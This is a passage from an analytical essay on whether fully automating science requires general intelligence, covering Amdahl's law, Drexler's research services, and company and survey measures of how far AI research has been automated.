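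Mentoring would change more, because trained models can be copied. A doctorate takes years and its holder eventually retires, so the profession has to keep teaching. Copying a trained model takes about as long as copying a large file, and Karnofsky expected PASTA systems to make temporary copies of themselves whenever they needed more workers. Teaching successors would end, and so would the conversations about visas and doubts. This matters a great deal for AI-completeness, because a judge could hide a Turing test inside the job when the machine had to respond to whatever a student said.

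Copying does not replace everything that mentoring does, however. Students often disagree with their mentors, and science benefits when they do. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason. In its model, a scientific community is guaranteed to converge on the right conclusions only if every theory has some chance of being proposed by somebody. If a theory lies in everyone's blind spot, the community will never consider it. A thousand copies of one AI model would largely share their blind spots. Developers could get more variety by training models in different ways, but this is an engineering task that does not require discussing films.

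Laboratory management deals partly with people and partly with things. Without human scientists, no one would need to persuade a colleague to give up a microscope slot. The microscope would still need scheduling, but software has long solved similar problems for airlines and factories. Someone would also still have to order reagents and repair the pipetting arm.

A machine could pass some of that work to outside firms. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests expanding the services of contract research organisations, which carry out stages of research for clients, such as early drug tests or applications for regulatory approval. An AI scientist could then order a mouse study with a software call. But if the contractor's technicians still handle the mice, people are still doing that work. PASTA would have to automate it too, since the definition covers the human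 activities that progress needs, wherever people do them.

The managerial task of keeping track of what has been tried would probably grow, because a thousand agents working at once would have far more failures to remember. In many laboratories, this is the unofficial job of a technician who remembers experiments from years ago. According to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), the difficulty of organising research is itself holding science back, and systems that automate research need to preserve past hypotheses, failed attempts and the reasons for decisions from one cycle to the next.

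Science without human scientists would still need some public communication. Communication meant to win fame would stop. Winning support for a budget is part of allocation. But medicine would need public communication even if people wanted only cures from it, because doctors have to know when to prescribe a new drug, patients have to agree to take it, and clinical trials need volunteers who trust them. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, mentions that even very capable AIs might be unable to do some key tasks because people don't instinctively trust them. Astronomy could probably do without public communication, unless telling people about the stars is part of the point of studying them.

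### Does science need people to understand it?

Tan believes science would still need human understanding. He compares automating science to bringing a forklift to the gym, which lifts the weights but makes nobody stronger. In his view, science has value only because people care about its questions, and progress comes from deep comprehension, so handing the understanding over to machines would defeat the purpose.

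The opposing view is that prediction and control are enough. A theory is good if it tells us what will happen and lets us change it, and a patient with cancer may not mind whether anyone knows why the drug works. Taniguchi and colleagues give the prediction half of this view a precise form, though they acknowledge that people judge theories in other ways too. They describe science as a cycle:

1. Each scientist observes a small part of the world.
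2. She forms her own ideas to explain what she has observed.
3. She writes a paper that puts the ideas into words or equations.
4. A reviewer compares the paper with the accepted theory by asking how probable each would make his own ideas. If the new theory makes them at least as probable, he accepts it. If it makes them half as probable, he accepts it half the time.
5. The community works from whichever theory is now accepted, and the cycle starts again.

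The reviewer's rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. Under suitable conditions, the community ends up accepting each theory about as often as its probability warrants, given everything anyone has observed. The knowledge belongs to the community as a whole, since no scientist has to see all the evidence and individual scientists may go on disagreeing with the result.

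Nothing in these steps requires the scientists to be human. Taniguchi and colleagues offer the model as a starting point for automating everything a scientific community does, including peer review, which Adam did not do. They expect slow progress in a mixed community if a machine's ideas are very unlike those of its human reviewers, who will reject most of its papers. A community of machines alone would avoid this problem, but people might be unable to understand its findings. The model can't show whether that would be a loss, because it leaves out funders, educators and how people use the results.

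If prediction and control are enough, machines need to explain their work only where people have to use it, approve it or avoid misusing it. If science also aims at understanding, they need to explain it in every field. The mathematician who could not make sense of one of OpenAI's manuscripts would lack the understanding he wanted even if a computer had checked every line of the proof.

Explaining a result well takes much more than printing a summary, because the explainer has to work out why a particular listener is confused. But an explainer can refuse questions unrelated to the result, so the reduction that worked for mentoring fails for a machine that explains only enzyme chemistry. A machine that explains all of science can refuse far fewer questions, because people also study law and film audiences.

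Tan goes further and argues that people must choose the ideas and evaluate the results themselves. He published the argument to introduce Hypogenic.ai, a platform on which scientists rate research ideas, so he has some interest in the conclusion. That conclusion does not follow from the fact that science is for people, because food is for people too and machines may cook it. But nobody can understand something on another person's behalf, so if "science" includes people's understanding, no machine could ever fully automate it, however intelligent it was. It seems more useful to count the explaining as part of automated science and to treat understanding as something people do with the result.

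### The last one per cent

Karnofsky argued in essays that PASTA would lead to explosive scientific progress, but later named full automation as the weakest point in the argument. If AI could automate only 99% of what progress needs, the remaining 1% could hold up the rest. AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance. Even an AI that could do everything people do might have to wait for the results of real experiments.

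A little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a project takes time T when people do all of it. A share s of the work stays at human speed, and machines do the rest k times as fast. The project now takes sT + (1 − s)T/k, so the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

As k grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/s. If 10% of the work stays at human speed, the project can go at most 10 times as fast, and if 1% does, at most 100 times. Real machines would fall short of these limits. With k = 100, for example, the speed-ups are about 9 and 50. Computer scientists call this result Amdahl's law and use it to work out when adding processors stops helping. If fundraising, which takes up about 9% of an American professor's working time, were the only thing to stay at human speed, the professor could get through the week's work at most 11 times as fast.

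The limit assumes that the slow work can't overlap with the rest. If a regulator takes a year to review an application, that drug arrives a year late, but the laboratory can work on other drugs in the meantime, so the delay has much less effect on how many drugs arrive in a decade. The limit also assumes that the slow share of the work is fixed and that the amount of science being done stays the same.

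*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people do with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that stays slow. It also notes a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is about using faster machines to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If a team still spends a tenth of its week choosing questions, and its machines do 100 times as much work as before in the rest, the team does 0.1 + 0.9 × 100, or about 90 times as much work in the week. Under Amdahl's law, it could finish the original project at most 10 times faster. Whether the team also does 90 times as much science depends on whether the extra experiments were worth doing.

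An economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for another possibility, that plenty of one kind of work may partly make up for a shortage of another. A laboratory that can run a million simulations may need fewer tests on real cells. The model measures this by σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. A higher σ means that one task can replace another more easily. Let L be the amount of human labour and s the share of research tasks that only people can do. With unlimited computing power, research capacity is at most

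L / s^(1/(1−σ)),

for any σ between 0 and 1. Without machines the capacity would be L, so dividing by L gives the largest possible speed-up. The values of σ in this table are only illustrations:

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 18 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 316 times | 10,000 times |

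The column for σ = 0 gives Amdahl's limit again, for a slightly different reason. Here the researchers whom machines have relieved of other tasks all move to the remaining ones. That doesn't work if the remaining task is waiting for a mouse to grow old, because more people can't speed it up. The other columns show that a modest amount of substitution raises the limit enormously, so how much the last 1% matters depends on σ as well as the share.

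Computing power is also limited. The same model caps research capacity at L + X, where L is human labour and X is computing power measured in the same units. If the machines add 50 times as much effort as the human researchers supply, the speed-up can't exceed 51, even where the table's limit is 10,000.

Physical work will probably speed up less than thinking. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) starts from optimistic scenarios in the literature, which suggest maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. It also surveys respondents on how plausible these figures are for their own projects and what would stand in the way. If the figures held, a project split evenly between thinking and bench work would go 40 times as fast. If 10% of the project stayed at human speed and the rest were split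 evenly, it would go only about 8 times as fast.

People can speed up some of the slow parts. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of Lean, which has made formal proofs easy to check, so theoretical fields may accelerate first. It also suggests AI could find suitable patients for clinical trials by screening their health records, which would save staff a lot of reading. Neither method would shorten a trial that must follow its patients for five years.

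Karnofsky accepts most of the worry. He says people could keep only a small set of tasks, and he admits that he has not spelled out how machines could do each of the others quickly. His main reply is that the automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because each of these helps to make more of the others. PASTA in this sense could leave out anthropology, which makes it look less like general intelligence, but it would still need mining permits and launch licences.

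The phrase "speed up" is vague, and the larger the speed-up, the more activities PASTA needs to do. If σ is 0 and PASTA must make science 10 times as fast, people could keep up to a tenth of the work. If it must make science 100 times as fast, they could keep only a hundredth, and PASTA would come closer to doing everything that scientists do.

However, much of the slow work, like the hardware obstacles, has little to do with intelligence. For example, a more intelligent applicant would wait just as long in a regulator's queue. Difficulty in automating the last 1% supports AI-completeness only when the obstacle is a task that a machine could do if it were more intelligent.

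### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how research could be automated without a general agent, meaning a single system that pursues its own goals across every kind of task. Its main example is AI research, which already consists of separate tasks, such as finding better training methods, assembling components and testing the result. Developers already use software for some of these tasks. As the software improves, it takes over more of them, and people move from technical work to describing what they want and judging what they get. Systems that build AI would then help build better AI-building systems, and no single system would need to improve itself or have its own goals.

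Drexler's argument that this automation will eventually be complete assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step, including research. It therefore can't show that machines could do science while remaining unable to do much else. Drexler also says the services together are as comprehensive as a general intelligence would be, so by the definition used here they are one. His account is a strong objection to the idea that science needs one all-purpose mind, but not to the idea that it needs general intelligence.

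Two of his points do bear on that idea. First, broad knowledge doesn't imply broad abilities. His example is a translation system, which might know a great deal and still only translate, like the perfect translator of mathematics books. Second, training a system hard for one bounded task tends to strip out whatever the task doesn't use, since anything else wastes computing power. This would help keep research services within bounds, but it works less well for the service that builds other services, because its task is to make whatever people ask for.

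Drexler also suggests a way to avoid some of the bottlenecks. He distinguishes human participation in research, which happens inside the cycle and can delay it, from guidance (setting goals and assessing results) and monitoring (watching for danger). People can guide and monitor from outside the cycle while the machines carry on, so this work would add nothing to s in the arithmetic above.

He makes this argument for basic research on AI, whose products need not affect the outside world directly. In medicine, he says, law, regulation and institutional rules usually require human oversight of treatment and of animal and human experiments, and this oversight "is not optional (it is part of the task)". AI could make it quicker, for example by describing a research plan in terms of its likely consequences for people. But if human approval is part of the task, then s stays above zero however capable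 the machines become, and fully automating medical research would also require a change in the law.

### The tasks that remain

Without human scientists, the duties that made the whole-enterprise reading trivially AI-complete would mostly disappear. The remaining activities are harder to classify. Machines would still have to choose questions across many fields, or work out what people want from them. They would have to notice when an approach has failed and find another, which the agents in the 2026 tests did badly. They would also have to learn new subjects, handle physical experiments, deal with regulators and patients, and, if understanding matters, explain what they found.

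Nobody has shown that any of these tasks is AI-complete, and nobody has built a system that does them all. Erdil and Barnett expect that a machine able to do a researcher's whole job could do many ordinary jobs too, but they based this on the job as people do it now. Each task might turn out to have its own specialised method, as chess did. Or every method good enough for the hardest task, perhaps recovering from a failed idea, might work equally well for running a hotel. On the needed-activities reading, calling science AI-complete means predicting the second outcome. Researchers can test that prediction by taking the first systems that manage the remaining tasks and giving them work unrelated to science.

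## Which meaning do forecasts, surveys and company targets use?

Most published targets for automating science cover only AI research. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher. Anthropic measures how much of its AI research its model Claude does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when machines will take over the coding at a leading AI company and then the rest of its research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide such research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. This is the research-function reading applied to one field. The main exception is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, issued in 2016. Its goal is a machine that can make a discovery worthy of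 a Nobel prize.

Even within one field, Chan and colleagues use "automation" for anything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage of research. The milestones below differ mostly in what work they leave to people. The quotations come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) (whose rating scale Anthropic borrowed), and Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*.

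| Milestone | What the machine must do | What people keep | Date or level | What calling it AI-complete would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated research intern | "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction" | Priorities, judging ideas and results, decisions to scale up, pause or release | September 2026, according to OpenAI | Even set tasks in AI research take general intelligence |
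| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" | Supervision, in an unstated amount | March 2028 | Supervised AI research takes general intelligence |
| Anthropic's "leads" level | Complete "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | Making the request, correcting course, approving the result | 26% of AI research work in August 2026 | No machine could lead all the tasks without general intelligence |
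| AI Futures Project's automated coder | All the coding at an AI company | Choosing experiments and interpreting them | Early 2027 in its 2025 scenario | Coding for AI research takes general intelligence |
| AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies | None of the research | Summer 2027 in the same scenario | Unsupervised AI research takes general intelligence |
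| Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge | Make a Nobel-worthy discovery "fully or highly autonomously" | Nothing if "fully", an unstated amount if "highly" | 2050 | One great discovery takes general intelligence |

The scenario in the table is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. It called the coding milestone a "superhuman coder". The group has since revised its dates, and its later forecasts use the term "automated coder".

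### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI announced both of its targets in October 2025. The Information reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. In June 2026 he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the company's research together with its staff, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). By September, OpenAI planned for its automated researcher to work under human supervision. None of these versions removes people from the research, although "automated AI researcher" sounds like a machine that replaces a researcher.

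OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had its intern, which it said could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. By OpenAI's own figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the preceding six months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that agents working alone succeeded at 35% of tasks of that length in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% to 46%.

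So the company's intern can do several days' work with help, but without help it fails at most tasks that take a single day. Human interns also need help, so both can be true. But the milestone is weaker evidence about AI-completeness than its name suggests, because a person may be supplying the ability in dispute.

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

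Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who all said that automation over the next five years would focus on coding and debugging rather than on analysing results or forming hypotheses. But two years later, OpenAI's agents did better at analysis than at building infrastructure. Staff may have given them only the easier analyses, though, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changes as models improve.

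So far, the interviewees have been right about hypotheses. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists told the company that the key ideas behind its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage had developed solutions jointly with the company's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. People may overrate their own contribution, but the agents' activity also suggests that most of the key ideas came from people, because high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote between January and August.

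### Epoch's sixty tasks and Anthropic's index

Measuring how much of a job machines have taken over requires a list of its tasks. O\*NET is too coarse for this. It gives "Computer and Information Research Scientists" fifteen tasks, and the first, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. In June 2026, Epoch AI therefore published its own list of over sixty tasks for research at a leading AI company, based on earlier literature and brainstorming.

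The tasks fall into six categories, which OpenAI has also used to classify its agents' work: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. "Run" includes monitoring training runs, maintaining large computer clusters and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch split a task whenever machines might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions where a task depends on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about whether machines can learn taste.

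Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do it all, and AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, and people mostly drive it and review everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close direction, and people make the decisions |
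| 4, "leads" | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves |
| 5, "autonomous" | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and invites corrections. It also warns that science without human scientists might not need every task on the list. For example, people write memos to summarise their main findings, but AIs may have other ways to share theirs. And if future systems make progress in a way that doesn't resemble human research at all, a list based on human work would miss it.

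This is the needed-activities reading applied to one field. A percentage based on the list could stay below 100% even if machines did all the research a company needs, because some listed tasks had become pointless. It could also reach 100% while people were busy with tasks that nobody had listed. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift towards checking that machines have designed and run their experiments correctly.

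Anthropic uses Epoch's scale for its own index, which it built by examining internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic describes level 5 as finding a problem, working out what it requires, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it, all without people. This is close to King's definition of an AI Scientist at full autonomy.

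Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic wants its measurements to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help. The 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way there, because even if Claude led every task, a person would still be supervising each one. Tasks also differ in importance. Owen's interviewees said that choosing a research direction takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's success, so machines could do 95% of the hours of work while people still made most of the important decisions.

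Agents also have difficulty joining tasks together. Scientific American reported in 2025 that Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues had tested 57 agents, which completed individual scientific tasks about 70% of the time but whole projects only 1% of the time. Failures that compound across steps can produce a gap like this. If a project has thirteen steps and each independently succeeds 70% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 1% of the time. Even at 95% per step, it would succeed only about half the time. Better agents can avoid this by noticing and repairing their mistakes, an ability that agents lacked in the 2026 tests on open problems.

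### Measuring speed instead

Another approach is to measure how much faster the research goes, regardless of who does which task, as Karnofsky's definition of PASTA does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

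METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speed-up was 1.9 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers said their progress came mainly from working with AI's help, not from fully autonomous contributions by AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

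Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

Under Amdahl's law, AI research could go 1.9 times as fast with people still doing up to 1/1.9, or about 53%, of the work. They could do a larger share if more of one kind of work could make up for a shortage of another. So although the speed-up is large enough to matter for safety, it implies very little about whether AI research requires general intelligence.

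Some readers drew stronger conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi puts the result several months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027* and says that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. She may well be right, because that threshold concerns speed. But the extrapolation to full recursive self-improvement also assumes that the work people still do will be as easy to hand over as the work they have already handed over.

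### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano's challenge is in one way narrower than the company targets, though it sounds more demanding than any of them. It requires only one great discovery, in any field, so a program that worked only in materials science could meet it. Success therefore wouldn't show that machines could do research in all fields.

The difficult part is the autonomy. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the researchers behind AlphaFold, so a narrow program has already contributed to work of this standard, but those researchers had chosen the problem. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, says that for a discovery to count as a machine's own, the machine would have to oversee the research from beginning to end, including deciding which questions to answer. If "highly autonomously" allows people to suggest the question, the challenge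 is much closer to what Adam did.

Forecasts for the challenge differ widely, and the wording probably explains some of the difference. King, who helps to organise the challenge, told Scientific American that success was almost certain and might take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, chief executive of the research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy discovery by AI "by 2030 at the latest". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubted that machines could work without human scientists, because machines lack the experience of the world that people draw new questions from. If he is right, the challenge requires something like general intelligence, even though a single discovery would meet it.

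The "Turing" in the name refers to a separate test. Kitano also asks whether a machine could pass for a top human scientist while making such discoveries. As with mentoring, how hard this is depends on how freely people may question the machine. Readers of a published paper can't question its author, but colleagues on a committee can ask anything, so a machine that could always pass for a scientist among colleagues would have solved an AI-complete problem. A machine could pass either test and fail the other. For example, it might cure Parkinson's disease but not be able to pass for a scientist. The organisers haven't settled whether an AI scientist would behave like a human one, or whether it would need general intelligence.

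### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, provide the clearest evidence of how much wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey. It had 2,778 respondents, who had all recently published at leading AI venues, and it asked about complete automation in two ways.

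One version of the question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The other version asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

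The second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one large task, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the second date is 69 years later. Grace and her colleagues could not account for the gap. They point out that respondents asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People thinking about a whole job may also consider parts that a list of tasks would leave out, such as noticing that a patient is frightened.

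In the 2022 edition, the same questions had produced 2060 and 2164, so the forecasts moved earlier by 13 and 48 years in a single year. Both versions asked respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, so the gap cannot be explained by respondents thinking people would insist on human surgeons.

Readers of the survey can reach different beliefs about automated science depending on which question they pick. "Every task" includes the tasks of an AI researcher, so Owen could report that over half of the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all of those tasks by 2044. He adds in a footnote that other phrasings led to different results, so the forecasts are not robust. A reader who thinks of science as an occupation could cite the same survey for a date in the twenty-second century. Owen also found that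 respondents agreed more about which jobs would be hard to automate than about when they would be automated, and that they put AI research among the harder jobs to automate.

### AI research first, or ordinary jobs first?

*AI 2027* and the argument by Erdil and Barnett seem to contradict each other on whether AI will automate research before other work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, machines take over AI research in the summer of 2027 and surpass the best people at every cognitive task around the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts also place the superhuman AI researcher before a machine that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the scenario and the later forecasts, automated AI research therefore comes before general intelligence, at least by a high standard of general intelligence. Erdil and Barnett instead expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary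 jobs before it can do a researcher's whole job.

However, they mean different things by research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues mean research on AI, whose experiments run on computers, inside a company that has strong reasons to use its own systems immediately. This is the research-function reading. Erdil and Barnett mean the whole job of a medical scientist or other researcher as people do it now, which is close to the whole-enterprise reading.

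Under these readings, both forecasts could be true. AI might take over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, and produce better systems that learn accountancy and customer service over the next few years. Medical scientists might still be among the last to be replaced, as Erdil and Barnett forecast, because their work requires someone to slice tissue.

The first of two remaining disagreements is whether AI research can be separated from other desk work. AI research doesn't require manual skill, but it does require the other abilities on Erdil and Barnett's list, such as coordinating with a team and keeping a long project going. A machine with those abilities could do a great deal of office work. Kokotajlo's side can reply that an AI company will train its systems on its own work first, and that machines working with copies of themselves need much less social skill. The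 evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this, since people still direct the long projects even at Anthropic and OpenAI.

AI research differs from every other field in how quickly general intelligence would follow from automating it, because its product is AI. Suppose a machine could carry out any project in AI research successfully. Then anyone could take a problem that people can solve, ask the machine to build a system that solves it, and run that system. Writing the request takes a moment, so every such problem would reduce to AI research. AI research would therefore be at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, even though its subject is narrow.

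As with the science of behaviour, the reduction works only if the science is finished. Human AI researchers can't yet build a system for every task, so a machine that only matched them couldn't either. It would first have to make the missing discoveries, which takes computing power as well as ideas. Chan and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett among those who think a shortage of computing power could hold back this progress, whereas in *AI 2027* the remaining steps take only months. METR saw no evidence that computing power, algorithms or data would be major bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has no confidence in that conclusion.
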